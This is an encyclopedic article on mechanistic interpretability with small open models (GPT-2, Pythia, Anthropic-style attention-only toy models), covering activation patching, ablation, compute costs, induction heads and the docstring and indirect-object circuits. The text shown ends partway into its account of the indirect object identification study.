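# Small open language models in interpretability research: GPT-2, Pythia, TinyStories and attention-only toy models

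## What an interpretability experiment needs and what it costs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers study the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the researcher Neel Nanda compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code.

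Much of the field's evidence comes from a few small language models that anyone can download and run. The best known is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Later ones include the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, models trained on simplified children's stories, and toy models of one to four layers trained only to be studied. Commercial language models are far larger and mostly closed, so it matters whether a mechanism found in a small model also exists in a large one. If it does, work on toy models carries over to models nobody has examined yet, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. If it does not, researchers have to study each model and task separately.

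GPT-2 is a poor language model by present standards. Researchers still use it because interpretability experiments need access to a model's internals and usually many runs, which take less compute on a small model.

### The parts of a transformer

All the models above are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer language model takes a text and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. A common word such as "paragraph" forms one token with the space before it, while "tokenized" splits into "token" and "ized".

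GPT-2 small, the smallest of GPT-2's four sizes, is a convenient specimen. It starts with a table lookup. Every token has its own list of 768 numbers, its embedding, and the model adds to this another 768 numbers that depend on the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Twelve layers follow, and each one adds to the stream. In a slightly simplified form of Rai and colleagues' notation, the stream at one position after layer *l* is

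*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *a* is the contribution of the layer's attention heads and *f* that of its MLP layer. Because layers only add, the final value is a sum with one term for each component, and a researcher can ask what each term contributed.

Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all. At every position, a head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. It takes the dot product of that position's query with the key there and at every earlier position, divides by the square root of 64, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The head's attention pattern is the table of these weights, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can draw on.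 The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, which a fourth matrix maps back to 768 numbers.

The MLP layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the 768 numbers by a matrix to get 3,072, one for each of the layer's neurons, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to 768. Before every read from the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size. This step, called layer normalisation, makes it harder to treat the whole computation as a plain sum.

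After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at each position into 50,257 scores, called logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The usual measure of how well the model predicts a text is its loss, the average over all tokens of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A loss of 4 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 2 percent.

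### Four operations on one prompt

The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* introduces TransformerLens, a free software library that Nanda wrote for interpretability research. It uses a one-sentence prompt that begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and stops at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small continues with "John", as an English speaker would.

**Caching** means running the model once and saving its intermediate results. The prompt has 17 positions, including a marker the library adds to the start of every text. The cache therefore includes a 17-by-17 attention pattern for each of the 144 heads, and a 768-number stream vector for each position before and after every layer.

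**The logit difference** is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary". On this prompt it is 4.276, which makes "John" about 72 times as probable as "Mary". If John gives the milk instead, the right answer is "Mary" and the difference is −2.738. The measure ignores whether the model expects a name at all, which is useful if the question is only how it chooses between the two. However, GPT-2 small favors some tokens by a constant amount whatever the prompt, and its bias toward "John" over "Mary" is 1.30, nearly a third of the 4.276. Anyone who measured only the one prompt would wrongly attribute that part of the difference to how the model processes the sentence.

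**Ablation** removes a component's contribution and measures how much worse the model performs. The notebook zeroes the values of a single first-layer head (head 8 in the code, though the text refers to head 7) while the model reads a sentence from the abstract of the GPT-2 paper. The loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, which makes the correct next token about four times less probable on average. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, though. If a head's output is never close to zero in normal use, zeroing it gives later layers inputs unlike those in training, and some of the damage comes from that mismatch. Mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over many texts, reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

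**Activation patching** replaces an activation with the same activation from a different input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and caches its activations, runs a corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation overwritten from the clean cache. Here the corrupted prompt is the sentence in which John gives the milk. If restoring one activation pulls the answer back from "Mary" to "John", that activation carries information on which the answer depends. The score is

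(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

with a logit difference in each place, so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means that it restored the clean answer in full. A patch that raised the difference from −2.738 to 0.769 would score one half. The constant bias towards "John" drops out, since it sits in all the terms alike.

The notebook patches the residual stream at the start of each layer and at each position in turn, which takes 12 × 17 = 204 patched runs. In the early layers, only the position of the second "Mary" matters, because it is the only token that differs between the prompts. Heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from zero) then move the information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Ablating the same places would have been less precise. An activation carries many facts at once (this is English, this is a sentence about a shop), and ablation destroys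 them all, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two prompts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

The direction of a patch affects what researchers can find with it. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that works only if it receives signals from both A and B. Restoring only one of them does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the answer, so only the second kind of patch finds them. If either A or B is enough by itself, corrupting one leaves the answer intact, but restoring either one works, so only the first kind finds them. Real models contain such backup components. Heimersheim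 and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 70 percent of the effect of a part that researchers had knocked out, so the part looked less than a third as important as it was.

Results also depend on how one corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a key word for a similar one with adding random noise to its embedding, the method used in an influential study of how GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, recalls facts. With noise, the effect of patching MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suggest, on what they describe as tentative evidence, that noise pushes the model into states it never enters on real text. They recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference, partly because measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. They also found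 that patching one head at a time, though quick, can miss important heads. On the John-and-Mary task, it found only one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. An earlier team had located all three by slower and more precise work.

The same operations are still standard. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score other models' answers, offers patching in both directions and zero ablation, with a caution that zeroing puts a model outside its normal range by construction.

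Caching, ablation and patching don't work through an interface that only takes in text and returns text. They read or change numbers in the middle of a computation, which runs on the company's server, and the server discards the intermediate results. Some interfaces also return the probabilities of a few likely next tokens. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so an outsider could measure it for "John" and "Mary" in a closed model. The outsider could also swap the names in the prompt and see the answer change, but this changes the input to every layer at once, so it can't isolate the effect of a single head.

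### Memory and runs

Computers usually store a weight as a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes, or a 16-bit number, which takes two. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters: 85 million in its twelve layers, 38.6 million in the embedding table (which the model reuses to produce logits) and under a million in the position embeddings. At 32 bits, they take up 496 MB. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 700 GB at 32 bits or 350 GB at 16 bits.

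Activations can take more memory than the model's weights. On a text of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 accepts, one copy of the residual stream at each of 12 layers is 12 × 1,024 × 768 numbers, about 38 MB. The attention patterns of the 144 heads are 144 × 1,024 × 1,024 numbers, about 604 MB, because each head stores a number for every pair of positions. TransformerLens' full cache also keeps the equally large scores before softmax, along with the queries, keys, values, neuron activations and several versions of the stream. The full cache takes about 1.9 GB, nearly four times as much as the weights. The 17-token prompt needs only about 12 MB, since attention patterns grow with the square of the length. A researcher can also set the library to save only one kind of activation.

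The Pythia suite is useful for comparing the requirements of larger models because EleutherAI built its eight sizes alike and, as *Pythia* (2023) describes, trained them on the same data in the same order. The table shows how much memory the weights alone require. It assumes 16 GB for the GPU that Google's free Colab notebooks have typically provided and 80 GB for a single research GPU such as Nvidia's H100.

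| Model | Weights at 32 bits | Weights at 16 bits | Attention heads | Machine that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 0.5 GB | 0.25 GB | 144 | any recent laptop |
| Pythia-2.8B | 11 GB | 5.6 GB | 1,024 | a free cloud GPU |
| Pythia-12B | 48 GB | 24 GB | 1,440 | one research GPU |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 700 GB | 350 GB | 9,216 | five to nine research GPUs |

These figures agree with the rules of thumb in the *Model Selection Guide* chapter of the online textbook *Interpretability*, which gives about 1 GB of GPU memory for Pythia-160M and 12 GB for Pythia-2.8B. The chapter also rates GPT-2 as fast even without a GPU.

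An experiment needs enough memory to run at all, and few enough runs to finish in a reasonable time. Patching every attention head once, for example, takes one run per head. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists Pythia-160M with 12 layers of 12 heads and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings, the same as GPT-2 small, so the sweep takes 144 runs. Pythia-12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so the sweep takes 1,440. Each run also takes more computation because the model has more weights. A layer of width *d* has about 12*d*² weights, a third of them in the attention heads and the rest in the MLP. Pythia-12B has a width of 5,120, so it has about 36 × 12 × 5,120², or 11.3 billion, weights, 133 times as many as the small model. Every weight is used for every token, so a run takes about 133 times as much computation, and the whole sweep about 1,330 times as much.

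Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts. At 17 tokens per prompt and two arithmetic operations per weight per token, a machine that sustains a trillion operations a second would finish the small model's sweep in three and a half minutes and the large model's in a little over three days. A laptop's processor is typically slower than that and a research GPU many times faster, but the ratio between the two times stays the same. A research GPU can therefore run the large sweep once, but it can't repeat it for every new idea, and new ideas in this work mostly come from looking at the last result.

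The difference in compute between small and large models grows when an experiment tests connections between components rather than single components. Path patching tests whether two components interact directly by letting the earlier one's changed output reach only the later one. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and Pythia-12B has just over a million. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse patches and refining only where those show an effect. For large models they point to approximations such as attribution patching, which are faster but less accurate.

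Training takes far more computation than analysis. Nanda trained each of his toy models on 22 billion tokens. Training a model the size of GPT-2 small on that much text would keep the same trillion-operation-per-second machine busy for more than four months, while the 500-prompt sweep took it minutes. This estimate assumes that training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as a plain run, because it also involves computing how to adjust the weights. Researchers who download GPT-2 or Pythia skip the training and run only the analysis, which is why open weights did more for those without a laboratory's budget than published training recipes could have. Researchers have to train models themselves only when the experiment changes the training itself, its text or its random starting point, and then the models have to be much smaller still.

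### TransformerLens

Researchers needed suitable software as well as cheap hardware. Nanda had worked on Anthropic's interpretability team, where he had an internal tool called Garcon for reading and editing activations. When he left to do independent research, he found plenty of good open software for using or training models but hardly any for examining them. He wrote in the TransformerLens project description that he was "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". In response, he wrote the library, first called EasyTransformer, and designed it to minimize the time between an idea and its result. He argued that people could solve many of the field's open problems with a small model in a Colab notebook.

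TransformerLens' *The Hook System* documents the mechanism behind these operations. Wherever an activation appears in the model, the library inserts a hook point, a module that passes its input along unchanged, and names it by layer and kind of activation. A user can attach a function to any hook point. As the model runs, the function receives the activation and may return nothing, in which case the run continues as normal, or a tensor of the same shape, which the model uses instead. Caching uses a function that only saves what it receives, ablation uses one that sets a head's slice to zero, and patching uses one that returns a tensor from an earlier cache. Two commands cover most uses. One runs a text and returns the logits with the whole cache, and the other runs a text with a given list of functions attached and detaches them afterwards. Functions that a user attaches by hand stay on until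 someone removes them, and a forgotten one can spoil later results unnoticed.

TransformerLens originally had its own transformer implementation and translated every supported model into it. Analysis code written for GPT-2 small could therefore run on another model after a change of model name. The main notebook, for example, finds an induction head in GPT-2 small and then repeats the search in a smaller related model. But every new architecture needed its own translation, and any mistake in it became a bug in the experiments that used it. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), announced in April, instead keeps the original Hugging Face code and adds hook points through a thin adapter for each architecture. On release it supported 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0.

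Earlier versions of TransformerLens rearranged a model's weights on loading, folding much of the layer normalisation into neighbouring matrices. This leaves the predictions unchanged but alters individual logits and activations. The constant preference for "John" is visible as a single vector only after this step. According to the library's migration guide, version 3 loads the raw weights and applies the old processing only on request, which affects comparisons between old and new results. The guide also lists support for splitting a model across several GPUs as missing, with the approach still undecided. According to the main notebook, users would want that option for models above about 7 billion parameters. Nine thousand models load with one line of code, but the interactive work the library was built for remains easiest on those that fit on a single device.

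At the small end, the library includes twelve toy models that Nanda trained, each 512 dimensions wide and one to four layers deep, with about 200 saved checkpoints apiece. Four of them have no MLP layers. These are simple enough that a researcher can read much of their computation directly from the weights, which no amount of patching makes possible in GPT-2 small.

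## Reading the weights of attention-only models

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published by the AI company Anthropic in December of that year, introduced the method for reading these models. It studied transformers with zero, one and two layers, all without MLP layers. Most of them had 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide, like GPT-2 small. The paper rewrites their arithmetic, in an equivalent form, as a sum of terms that a person can look up in tables of words.

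### From a product to a sum

Once the attention weights are fixed, an attention-only model does little more than multiply its vectors by constant matrices and add the results. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding, so a researcher can trace the contribution of a single head or word all the way to the output.

An MLP layer breaks this. For example, some neurons turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. If one head sends such a neuron 3 and another sends it −2, it receives 1 and outputs 1. Separately, the two inputs would have given 3 and 0, which don't add up to 1, so there is no unique way to divide the output between the two heads.

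Softmax makes attention weights a nonlinear function of the text. Elhage and colleagues get around this by imagining two runs of the model. The first records every head's attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns as constants, which makes its logits a linear function of the input tokens. They can then study where a head attends separately from what it does with the information there.

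Layer normalisation still complicates reading the weights because it multiplies each vector by a scale factor that depends on the text. The terms of the sum keep their meaning, but their relative sizes change from one position to the next.

### Zero layers and one layer

A model with no layers turns a token into its embedding and the embedding straight into logits. Write *t* for a list of about 50,000 zeros with a single 1 in the current token's place, *E* for the embedding matrix and *U* for the matrix that produces logits. Then

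logits = *UE t*

The product *UE* is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and each entry gives how much one token raises the logit of a possible next token. The zero-layer model has no access to earlier tokens, so at best it can approximate the logarithm of how often each token follows each other token in its training text, which is a table of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. The same product appears in the formula for every larger transformer, where it helps with pairs that no general rule predicts, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

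A layer of attention heads adds more routes from input to output. Call a head's query, key and value matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, and its output matrix *O*. Multiplying everything out gives the logits at position *i*:

logits(*i*) = *UE t*(*i*) + Σ *A*(*i*, *j*) *UOVE t*(*j*)

The sum runs over every head and over every position *j* up to and including *i*. *A*(*i*, *j*) is the head's attention weight, the result of applying softmax to the scores

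score(*i*, *j*) = *t*(*i*)ᵀ *EᵀQᵀKE t*(*j*)

if one leaves out a constant divisor. Elhage and colleagues call this rewriting path expansion, since each term is one path from an input token to the output.

A head's QK circuit is *EᵀQᵀKE*, a table over pairs of tokens. Each entry gives the score with which one token, as the current word, attends to the other as an earlier word. The OV circuit, *UOVE*, is also a table over pairs of tokens. Each entry gives the effect of an earlier token, once the head attends to it, on the logit of a possible next token. The individual numbers in *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O* have no meaning by themselves, but the rows and columns of these two tables correspond to tokens. Position doesn't complicate the OV table, because Anthropic's models added position information only to the inputs of queries and keys, not to the residual stream.

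A head with 64-dimensional queries in a model of width 768 has about 197,000 weights, while its two expanded tables have 2.5 billion entries each. Researchers rarely need to write out the full tables, because they can store each one as a product of thin matrices and compute only the rows they want. Elhage and colleagues say that the choice of algorithm often determines whether such a calculation is painfully slow on a GPU or instantaneous on a CPU.

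One reads a head by looking for an earlier token A, a current token B and a next token C such that B attends strongly to A and A strongly raises the logit of C. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "A … B C" a skip-trigram. They found examples by searching the two tables for large entries. After "Israel", for instance, the token "K" makes "nes" more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other skip-trigrams reflect the spelling rules of LaTeX or HTML.

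Most heads in the one-layer model use much of their capacity for copying, where attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Elhage and colleagues measured this with the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, and by this test 10 of the 12 heads were copying heads. They treat this as strong evidence rather than proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some attended tokens. Some heads also copy words that the tokenizer splits differently when no space precedes them. For example, " Ralph" with a space is one token, but "Ralph" without a space is split into "R" and "alph". These heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

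### An error visible in the weights

One-layer models make a kind of mistake that follows from the formula. Suppose a single head learns the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK table must make both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV table must make "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The OV table doesn't depend on the current word, so the head raises both logits whenever it attends to "keep". If the attention weight is one half and both OV entries are 4, the head adds 2 to each logit, whether the current word is "in" or "at". This also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

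In general, the head can only represent a function of three words as a product of two functions of two words, *f*(A, B) × *g*(A, C). A model could avoid the error by giving the two phrases to different heads, but it has only 12 heads for the whole language. Elhage and colleagues think the trade is probably good for the model overall. They often found such errors in the expanded weights, but did not measure how much the errors add to the loss. They considered the case an early example of using interpretability to explain a failure that would seem baseless to someone who saw only that the model sometimes gives "at mind" too much probability.

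### Whether one layer amounts to a table

Elhage and colleagues described one-layer attention-only models as ensembles of bigrams and skip-trigrams whose tables anyone can read off the weights. The description is false as a mathematical claim, which is how some readers took it. A language with four strings shows this: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict the last.

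In a sum of skip-trigrams, each earlier letter contributes a fixed amount, *a*, *b*, *c* or *d*, to T's logit minus F's logit. To get every string right, *a* + *c* and *b* + *d* must be positive, and *a* + *d* and *b* + *c* must be negative. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so they cannot all have the right sign. The letter Q adds the same constant to all four sums, so the contradiction remains.

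A one-layer model with two heads solves the task anyway. If B is present, one head attends from Q to B and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to C or D and writes T for C and F for D. The other head does the same with A in place of B and the answers reversed. This works because a head's attention weights add up to one, so strong attention to one word reduces attention to all the others, an effect that a skip-trigram table doesn't capture.

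Trained models also use this freedom, at least when the task requires it. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained very small models on a symbolic version of the John-and-Mary task, and a model with one layer and two heads solved it perfectly. A table that adds a fixed amount for each earlier occurrence of a name cannot solve this task, because a name that occurs once has to score higher than both a name that occurs twice and a name that doesn't occur.

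Defenders of the framework reply that skip-trigrams compete for attention, much as proteins compete for a binding site. A table of binding strengths is still correct when a strong binder blocks a weak one, but a reader has to keep the blocking in mind. Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that attention depends on all the earlier tokens. Critics answer that a single entry then has no meaning without the others, or without the text the model usually reads. They imagine a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but is inactive in computer code because it attends to Python keywords instead. Someone who read its skip-trigrams one by one would not see that the keywords turn it off.

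It is unclear how much this matters for models of ordinary language. An informal check found that skip-trigrams and bigrams describe such a model fairly well but not closely. Thinking in skip-trigrams can still mislead, and a commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* blamed this habit for a later misreading of a one-layer model. The formula for the logits is exact apart from the scaling, but the list of skip-trigrams is a summary that leaves out the competition.

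Even with the exact formula, Elhage and colleagues claim only a limited kind of understanding, which they compare to having the weights of a giant linear regression or knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is understood, but it has too many contents for anyone to remember.

### Two layers and the induction head

Heads in the second layer can read what the first layer wrote into the residual stream through their queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition passes information through two heads in a row, and the pair then acts like one extra head, which they call a virtual attention head.

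Expanding the logits of a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer gives one direct path, 24 single-head terms and 144 virtual-head terms. To test whether the virtual heads mattered, Elhage and colleagues froze the model's attention patterns and reran it with head outputs saved from earlier runs, cutting off all paths through more than a chosen number of heads. Removing the virtual heads changed the loss very little. Most of what the second layer added came from K-composition, which the model used to build induction heads.

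An induction head continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", the name has appeared once, and the text has just reached a second "D". The right continuation is "urs", and two heads produce it together:

1. A first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it. At the first "urs" it copies over the identity of the preceding token, so the stream there now contains a mark for "D" as well as the token "urs" itself.
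2. At the second "D", a second-layer head computes its query from the current token. Its keys come from the marks that the first head left, so the query for "D" matches the position marked "D", which is the position of "urs".
3. The second-layer head attends to "urs", and its OV circuit copies it, raising the logit of "urs".

If the current token hasn't occurred before, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text and adds next to nothing.

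The attention score for the second step is one term in the expanded QK circuit. This term compares the token at position *i* with the token at position *j* − 1 through the table *EᵀQᵀKPE*, where *P* is the product of the previous-token head's *O* and *V* matrices. An induction head needs this table to give high scores to identical tokens, and its OV table to copy. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of both tables, and all the induction heads were at the extreme positive end for both. They considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. But strong composition could also have had negative eigenvalues, so the sign was real evidence.

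They also ran the heads on random tokens repeated three times, so knowledge of English could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier copy. A head in a one-layer model can't do this in general. The trick with "R" and " Ralph" depends on spellings the model learned in training, while an induction head needs only the repetition. *Attention with Markov* also found that models with two or more layers consistently developed an induction mechanism and single-layer models could not, when trained on Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before.

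Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the software behind their diagram of which heads compose. To shorten a calculation, the code reordered a chain of matrices, which works for eigenvalues but not for the norms the diagram needed. The original diagram showed second-layer heads drawing on a single first-layer head. In the corrected one, two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The three steps above still describe the simplest form of the circuit, but the circuit in that model was a little more complicated. They also proposed that induction heads drive much of language models' ability to learn from the text in their context.

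### Open toy models

The formulas apply to any attention-only transformer. Nanda, a co-author of the Anthropic paper, trained four of these as part of the 12 toy models in TransformerLens, which come in three versions at each depth. One version has only attention heads. Another also has ordinary MLP layers with GELU, the smooth nonlinear function used in GPT-2. The third replaces GELU with SoLU, a function that Anthropic designed to make single neurons easier to interpret. In Anthropic's blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35 to 60 percent, though it may also have hidden other features.

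The models were trained on web text and Python code, with code making up about a fifth. Python has strict and visible patterns, which makes it easier to find a behaviour worth explaining. Nanda's *SoLU_4L512W_C4_Code* (2022) was uploaded on 20 October 2022. Even the four-layer model with MLPs, Nanda's *GELU_4L512W_C4_Code*, fits in a 254 MB file, and its repository includes the random starting weights as well as the trained ones. The models are still in use. Hugging Face, which hosts them, counted 23,007 downloads of Nanda's one-layer *SoLU 1L512W C4 Code* in one month of 2026, though such counts include automatic downloads.

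The models came with Neuroscope, a website Nanda built that has a page for each neuron of many models. Each page shows the 20 passages of text, each 1,024 tokens long, that activated the neuron most. A pattern in those passages suggests what the neuron detects, but weaker activations may mean something else. The models also came with Nanda's list of open problems, many of which start from the framework paper. One is to find out whether adding MLPs to a one-layer model gets rid of errors like "keep … in bay". Another is to find what structures three- and four-layer attention-only models have beyond induction heads. For this, Nanda suggests looking for tasks that a model can do and a model with one fewer layer cannot.

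### The docstring circuit

Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) took up that suggestion in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, working under Nanda's supervision during a training programme. They compared the three- and four-layer attention-only models on code, looking for places where the larger one did much better. The clearest case was the docstring, a description that programmers write inside a Python function. In one common style, each line about an argument begins with ":param" and the argument's name, and the arguments appear in the order the function lists them. If a function takes `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`, and the docstring has covered `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`. The four-layer model got the next name right about 75 percent of the time.

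The model could choose the next argument name in a docstring by, for example, counting lines, or by finding the last name mentioned in the docstring, looking it up in the function's definition, and copying the name after it. To study the second method alone, Heimersheim and Janiak added extra arguments to the definition so that line-counting would give the wrong answer. On these harder prompts the model still chose the right name 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing.

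They then patched activations from corrupted prompts into clean ones, averaging over 50 prompts. Each corruption put random words in place of the answer in the definition, the other names in the definition, or the names in the docstring. A, B and C stand for the arguments, where C is the answer and the prompt ends on the third "param". Heads are labelled by layer number and then head number, both counted from zero.

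| Head | Moves information from | to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (probably) | the second "param" | B in the docstring |
| 1.4 | B in the docstring | the third "param" |
| 1.4 | B in the definition | the comma after it |
| 2.0 | that comma | C in the definition |
| 3.0 and 3.6 | C in the definition | the third "param" |

By the last layer, the final position contains information about B, because head 1.4, acting as an induction head, has attended to the B that followed an earlier "param" and copied it. The position of C in the definition also contains information about B, which reached it through the comma. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match the information at these two positions, attend to C and copy it. The two-head induction circuit also relies on a position storing information about what came before it, but here that information moves in two steps because a comma separates the names.

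Head 1.4 does two different jobs in this prompt, and it has others. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text cuts the model's accuracy from 93 to 25 percent on prompts that need induction, and from 100 to 4 percent on prompts that depend on an earlier line with deeper indentation. Even in a model this small, a label like "induction head" therefore describes only what a head does on some texts.

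Head 1.4 also attends more to B than to A in the docstring, although both follow a "param". Heimersheim and Janiak expected the model to use its position embeddings for this, but swapping the embeddings of A and B made little difference. The position information came from head 0.4 instead, which gives nearly the same score to every earlier position. Its weight on each one therefore shrinks as the text gets longer, and this difference is enough for the model to tell the two lines apart.

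To test the whole account, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads intact and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from corrupted prompts. With only these eight heads intact, the model chose the right name 42 percent of the time, which recovers about two thirds of the full model's margin over guessing. Keeping three more heads raised this to 58 percent. Removing two heads from the full model raised its accuracy from 56 to 72 percent, so some heads lower accuracy on this task. The test doesn't check everything in the table because, as the documentation page *Docstring official* of a circuit-finding library points out, Heimersheim and Janiak patched whole heads, not the particular connections they had found between them. A head that sent its information along a different route would also have passed the test.

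The starting point also turned out to be partly luck. The circuit needs only three levels of heads, yet the three-layer attention-only model couldn't do the task. Heimersheim and Janiak later found that three-layer models with MLPs could, and they attributed the difference to coincidence. Nanda thought the smaller model might have been too narrow or trained on too little Python. With only four layers, this work had already gone back from reading tables to patching, the method that GPT-2 small requires, and its account was openly incomplete.

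### The missing MLP layers

Researchers have a nearly exact account of attention-only models with two layers or fewer, but these models lack most of what a real language model contains. Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain even less of a real model than the third of its parameters outside the MLP layers, since many attention heads read from MLP layers or write to them. They did find attention-only circuits in large models, including induction heads, and these run through the residual stream much as they do in the toy models.

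The expansion also partly applies to models with MLPs. In a one-layer transformer, the input to each neuron is a sum of the same kind as the logits, so one can tabulate how much every token excites the neuron, both directly and through each head. Each neuron's effect on the logits is also linear. Only the activation function between the two is nonlinear, and a researcher can work around it if the neuron responds to one recognizable thing. Most of the neurons Elhage and colleagues examined did not, except for some about 5 percent of the way through the layers, which responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They suspected superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

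## Intervention experiments on GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has MLP layers, so researchers can't expand it into tables of words and read its behaviour from them. Instead, they patch and ablate its components, and they have done so often enough that specialists know some of its attention heads by number.

### The release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reports that OpenAI withheld the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI released the 355-million model in May and the 774-million one in August, by which time it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It released the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, along with its code on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI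 Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also cited a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the largest model's text 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next size down.

OpenAI never released WebText, the 40 GB of internet text it trained the GPT-2 models on, so researchers who need similar text use OpenWebText, an open imitation. Because OpenAI also released no intermediate checkpoints, researchers cannot study how circuits formed in GPT-2 during training. It released only one trained copy of each size, so findings about GPT-2 small come from a single seed.

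Most interpretability researchers settled on the smallest GPT-2 model because it takes little compute to run. GPT-2's tokenizer also suits patching, since many common first names are a single token, so prompts with different names line up position by position. Existing tools and results then made the model more appealing. The first large circuit study published its code in an early version of TransformerLens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which examines why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, reuses that study's task partly to compare its findings with the published circuit.

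In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*. The lens applies the matrix that produces logits to the residual stream at earlier layers, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the largest GPT-2, the early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses, but by the middle layers the final prediction often ranked near the top. For example, after the fragment "an aut", one early guess for the next token was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on the correct "oregressive".

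Nostalgebraist warned that the logit lens shows only part of what the activations contain. Nostalgebraist at first concluded that the model discards its input after the first layer. Readers suggested measuring the distance from the input as well as from the output, which showed that some input tokens stay fairly prominent for many layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for two other open model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In GPT-2, though, researchers came to use it routinely to see which words a single head or MLP layer promotes.

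### Tracing a circuit back from the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, tried to explain a complete behaviour of GPT-2 small, from the input tokens to the prediction. They chose the John-and-Mary task, which they called indirect object identification. In one of their prompts, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". A simple rule for solving the task is to find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

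They generated prompts from 15 templates, with 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, each a single token. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, and the average probability of the right name was 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the model, probably because the paper scores answers more strictly or uses different prompts.

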